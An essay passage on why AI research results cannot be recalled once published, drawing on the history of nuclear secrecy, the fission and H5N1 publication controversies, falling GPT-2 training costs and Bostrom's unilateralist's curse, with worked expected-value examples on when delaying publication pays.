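The simplest reason is that nobody can collect all the copies. In 1979 the US Department of Energy went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The attempt failed and, as MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* (1996), it drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of its guesses. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a detailed weapons report that officials had declassified by mistake. It was on the public shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. By the late 1980s the bomb's design was in an illustrated coffee-table book.

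People can sometimes repair the harm even though the information stays public, as when a software company fixes a published flaw. But repair can be much harder. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to replace the locks in each building. There is no remedy once a competitor has learned how to train better models.

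Publishing a result also removes much of the risk of trying the same idea, and withdrawing the paper doesn't restore that risk. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would earn $30 million if it worked. A company that gives it a 30 percent chance of working expects to lose $1 million (0.3 × 30 − 10). If a rival then shows that the idea works, the company may raise its estimate of its own chance to 80 percent and expect to make $14 million (0.8 × 30 − 10).

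Several governments changed their minds in this way about nuclear weapons. According to MacKenzie, the Soviet government doubted until 1945 that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, it turned a modest research effort into an all-out programme. Britain's test in 1952 suggested to the French that a country could build a bomb without being a superpower, and China's in 1964 suggested to developing countries that a country could do so without being highly industrialized. A company loses this kind of confidence only if someone shows that the original result was wrong. DeepMind showed that OpenAI's rule for dividing compute was wrong, but competitors then had a better rule.

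Later work also incorporates a finding, so people can use it without the original paper. Shevlane and Dafoe note that even a paper without code often prompts other researchers to make its idea easier to apply. This happened in the diffusion cascade after GPT-3. Other developers also built DeepSeek's training algorithm into their own recipes, which would still work if DeepSeek withdrew its paper.

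Employees also take findings with them when they leave, as Anthropic's founders did with the scaling laws. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos left their written records there under an agreement with the Americans, but they then helped compile a working manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle clearly. Klaus Fuchs was especially helpful because he had been passing the same information to the Soviet Union and remembered it very well.

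### The falling cost of GPT-2

A finding reaches more people as it becomes cheaper to use. In 2019, students at Brown University estimated that training their copy of the largest GPT-2 cost about $50,000. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate for the original from Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, of about $43,000 for 32 of Google's chips running for seven days at $8 an hour each. In January 2026, Karpathy spent three hours and about $73 training a model that did slightly better than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests.

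The cost had therefore fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or roughly 2.5 each year. The price of an hour on one chip fell only from $8 to about $3. Most of the saving came from needing far fewer chip-hours, about 24 instead of 5,376, because newer chips are much faster and researchers have found better training methods.

Many of these improvements came from another public project. gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026) gives most credit to Muon, a newer algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters. Karpathy spent a day trying to replace it with the standard algorithm and could not. Within a week of the first run, the record on his public leaderboard fell from 3.04 hours to 2.76. Publication thus helped lower the cost of using what OpenAI had published in 2019.

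The $73 covers one successful run and excludes the earlier experiments. Karpathy's model also has a newer design, so it matches GPT-2's scores without being a copy. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes the smallest version of GPT-2, so its $20 price does not belong to the same series.

The people who copied GPT-2 in 2019 needed a sponsor or a research budget, but many students could now pay to do it themselves. Falling costs extend what Shevlane and Dafoe called the Goldilocks zone to people with less money. If the cost of training a $100 million model fell at the same rate, a group with $100,000 could train an equivalent after about seven and a half years, though the rate for large models may be quite different because few people can afford to experiment on them. The leading developers would have moved on by then, so falling costs matter more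 for misuse than for competition at the frontier.

### Knowledge that can be lost

The best evidence that people can lose a technology after disclosing it comes from nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, because anyone who wanted them would have to reinvent much of the design instead of copying it.

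Their argument depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have not written down and perhaps cannot. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes them contrasting it with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and store in documents or computer files. Explicit knowledge that is widely stored survives anything short of a social catastrophe, but tacit skills decay if nobody practises them.

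MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of weapons laboratories and studied how the bomb had spread. The physicists who started Los Alamos had underestimated how much they would have to learn. Eugene Wigner thought it would be easy to put a bomb together once the plutonium was ready. The first plan for the laboratory called for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

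Britain's programme came closest to a direct test of copying, because it tried to reproduce the Nagasaki bomb with the help of people who had worked on it. None of these people knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not dissolve or react with. The explosive parts shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. The work took five years, longer than the original project. Pakistan reportedly received a complete design from China and still needed several years to master it. Iraq bought computers, furnaces and precision equipment, but it lacked skilled staff and had not settled on a practical design by 1991.

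Missing skill was not the only possible cause of these delays. Most countries had to produce the plutonium or uranium as well as design the bomb, and some spent much less than the Americans had. Designers who opposed a ban on nuclear tests also had a reason to say that only testing could teach good judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged these problems. They also accepted that people would probably never stop believing a bomb was possible, a belief that makes reinvention more likely.

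Training a very large language model also takes practical skill, as EleutherAI found when it tried to match GPT-3. But MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined a gap of about two generations in which nobody designed a weapon. AI developers train new models all the time, so experienced engineers keep passing on what they know.

Programmers also turn skill into software, as Nvidia did with Megatron-LM. With Karpathy's program, the user chooses the number of layers and the program calculates the other settings. MacKenzie calls such a tool a black box because people can use it without knowing how to build it. Iraq's experience suggests that black boxes do not remove the need for skill, though copying a program is easier than learning to use a furnace.

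Tacit knowledge gives very uneven protection to the four layers of disclosure:

| Layer | Would it fade if nobody used it? | What a developer can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | No, people would remember that it worked | The method and its cost |
| Return to compute | No, it is a formula that others can check on small models | Results from larger models |
| Recipe | Partly: the written settings would last, but the skill of running large training jobs might not | Software, practical advice and failed attempts |
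| Artefacts | No, as long as someone keeps a copy | Newer versions |

Tacit knowledge therefore protects only the recipe, and mainly from groups that have never trained a large model. A group with the recipe still has to train the model, just as a country with the blueprint of a bomb still has to build the bomb. A file of weights is the finished product, so anyone who copies it has exactly what the developer had. Developers that want to control access to a model have to decide how to do so before they release its weights.

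### The fission papers of 1939 and 1940

Physicists learned in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split. A bomb would also require a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. In a memoir printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, the physicist Leo Szilard recalls writing from America to Frédéric Joliot in France on 2 February. He proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the subject privately, and publish nothing if splitting uranium did release neutrons.

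In March, Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to withhold their group's papers. Enrico Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to follow the majority. Within days they learned that Joliot's team had published, so withholding the papers no longer served much purpose.

Szilard's group tried again that spring with Niels Bohr's help, and leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing. Joliot refused, apparently because of an American letter in *Physical Review* sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official history. Physicists went on publishing freely for about another year. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*, a physicist who was working in parallel with Fermi remembers the months before September 1939 as "a kind of collaboration by publication".

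In April 1940 Gregory Breit, an American physicist, proposed a committee to control what American journals published. This attempt at secrecy worked much better than the earlier one. The war in Europe had given physicists a stronger reason to keep quiet, and the committee could work through the journals. According to Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), more than a year passed between the first concerted attempt at secrecy and fairly complete self-censorship. APS News (2024) reports that the editor of *Physical Review* sent a group of withheld papers for publication only in March 1946.

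The physicists were too late to hide the idea of a chain reaction but still had useful data to protect. Fermi's group measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons, found that it would be a cheap and effective material for a reactor, and kept the measurement secret. German physicists relied on a less accurate measurement by Walther Bothe and gave up on graphite. They might not have changed course if Fermi had published, but they would have had a good reason to measure again.

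Stopping publication can itself reveal information. Time reported that American scientific journals had adopted voluntary censorship and that *Physical Review* was coming out once a month instead of twice. In 1940 two Soviet physicists published a discovery about uranium in *Physical Review* and got no response from the Americans. Ptak, a bookseller who quotes a history by Herbert York, relays a Soviet physicist's view that the lack of response helped convince the Soviets that America was working on a bomb. An AI laboratory that stops publishing on one subject may give its rivals a similar hint.

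### The H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012

Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In 2011 they submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December a biosecurity board that advises the US government recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers announced a pause in such experiments the next month. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and recommended publishing them, which the journals did in May and June.

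Withholding the details was easier to organize than it had been with fission, because it involved two teams, two journals and an official board. But it delayed their publication by only about six months. Fouchier had already described his main result at a conference, so people knew it could be done before the board gave its advice. Officials also found no practical way to send the details only to people who needed them, such as scientists watching for dangerous mutations in wild viruses.

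The delay did give the board better information. The revised papers made clear, for example, that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. By contrast, the physicists in 1940 already thought their results were dangerous and wanted to keep them from Germany.

AI developers would find either arrangement hard to copy. They can publish on their own websites, so no editor can hold a paper back, and they work for competing companies in countries that do not trust one another.

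### Why one publisher is enough

Joliot's refusal was enough to defeat the 1939 agreement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse the general problem. When any one of several groups can act alone, the group with the most favourable view of the action decides for everyone. If N groups make independent decisions and each has a probability p of publishing, the chance that at least one does is:

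P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten groups each have an independent 5 percent chance of publishing a result, the chance that at least one of them makes it public is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent.

The unilateralist's curse can occur even when no one is selfish or biased. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, an action would do one unit of harm, and each group's estimate of its value has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single group would wrongly judge the action beneficial about 16 percent of the time. With four groups, at least one would make this mistake about half the time.

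A group can allow for this by setting itself a higher standard. In a related model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when four groups face the same choice, each should act only if it estimates a benefit of at least one unit, rather than any benefit above zero. Groups can also share their reasoning or defer to an institution. As an example of deferring, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the article, mentions scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for information prone to misuse.

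The 40 percent figure depends on the ten decisions being independent. Companies that read the same evidence and watch one another will often make the same decision, which makes it less likely that at least one publishes. But a company that expects a rival to publish may hurry to publish first and get the credit. The number of groups that could publish also grows as more of them make the discovery. OpenAI could keep its method for training o1 secret, but it could not stop DeepSeek from publishing, four months later, a method that worked.

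The unilateralist's curse does not always justify restraint. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. They also analyze the reverse case, in which everyone must agree and one overcautious group can block something useful. A rule that let any laboratory veto another's paper would have this problem.

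### When waiting is worth the cost

Because a developer cannot take a result back, it may want to learn more before publishing. An example with invented numbers shows when this is worth doing. Suppose that publishing a result is worth +10 to society with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. Publishing now is worth, on average:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

If publishing turns out to be good, waiting a year lowers its value by 2, to 8. If the developer learns during the year which case holds, it publishes in the good case and stays silent in the bad one, for an expected value of 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. If it learns nothing, publishing at the end of the year has an expected value of 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 12 = 0, the same as never publishing.

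Waiting is better in the first comparison only because publication is permanent. If the developer could publish now and withdraw a bad result after it had done 2 points of harm instead of 12, publishing now would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2. That is more than waiting would be worth, even if a year's wait revealed everything.

A rival may publish the same result first. Suppose that it does so just before the end of the year, before the developer has learned anything. Society then gets the good or bad outcome without the benefit of the developer's research, which is worth 0 on average. If q is the chance that the year would reveal the answer and r is the chance that a rival publishes first, and the two are independent, waiting is worth:

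4.8 × q × (1 − r)

| Chance of learning the answer | Chance that a rival publishes first | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4.8 | Wait |
| 100% | 40% | 2.9 | Wait |
| 50% | 40% | 1.4 | Wait, but only just |
| 50% | 60% | 1.0 | Publish now |
| 0% | Any | 0 | Publish now |

If the developer is certain to learn the answer, waiting remains better until r, the chance that a rival publishes first, reaches 75 percent. A company may stop waiting sooner because it also cares about credit. If it would lose 3 points by coming second, publishing now becomes better for it once r passes 46 percent. Rivals can reduce this problem by agreeing to wait for the same evidence. If they all kept to the agreement, r would fall to zero.

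According to Bostrom and colleagues, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that uranium might make an extraordinarily powerful bomb and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told his colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on one, and this helped start Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. He could still leave the project, but his colleagues would keep the knowledge he had given them.

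The permanence of publication is a reason to delay only if the publisher could learn something in the meantime that would change the decision. When OpenAI delayed GPT-2, it never said what that would be. A delay can still be worthwhile for other reasons, for example if defenders use the time to prepare effectively.

Defenders of publication can reply that withholding also causes permanent losses. A developer can publish a withheld result later, but other people will still have spent the intervening time without it. In the example, if the loss from a year's delay rises from 2 to 8, waiting is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, no more than publishing at once, even if the year reveals everything.

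Withholding a result can cause large losses. If a dangerous flu virus had begun to spread while the H5N1 details were secret, scientists might have missed mutations that signaled the danger. If DeepMind had kept its correction to the scaling laws private for another year, other companies would probably have spent more money and electricity on models that were too large for their training data. Governments also lose time to prepare if a laboratory hides what its newest model can do.
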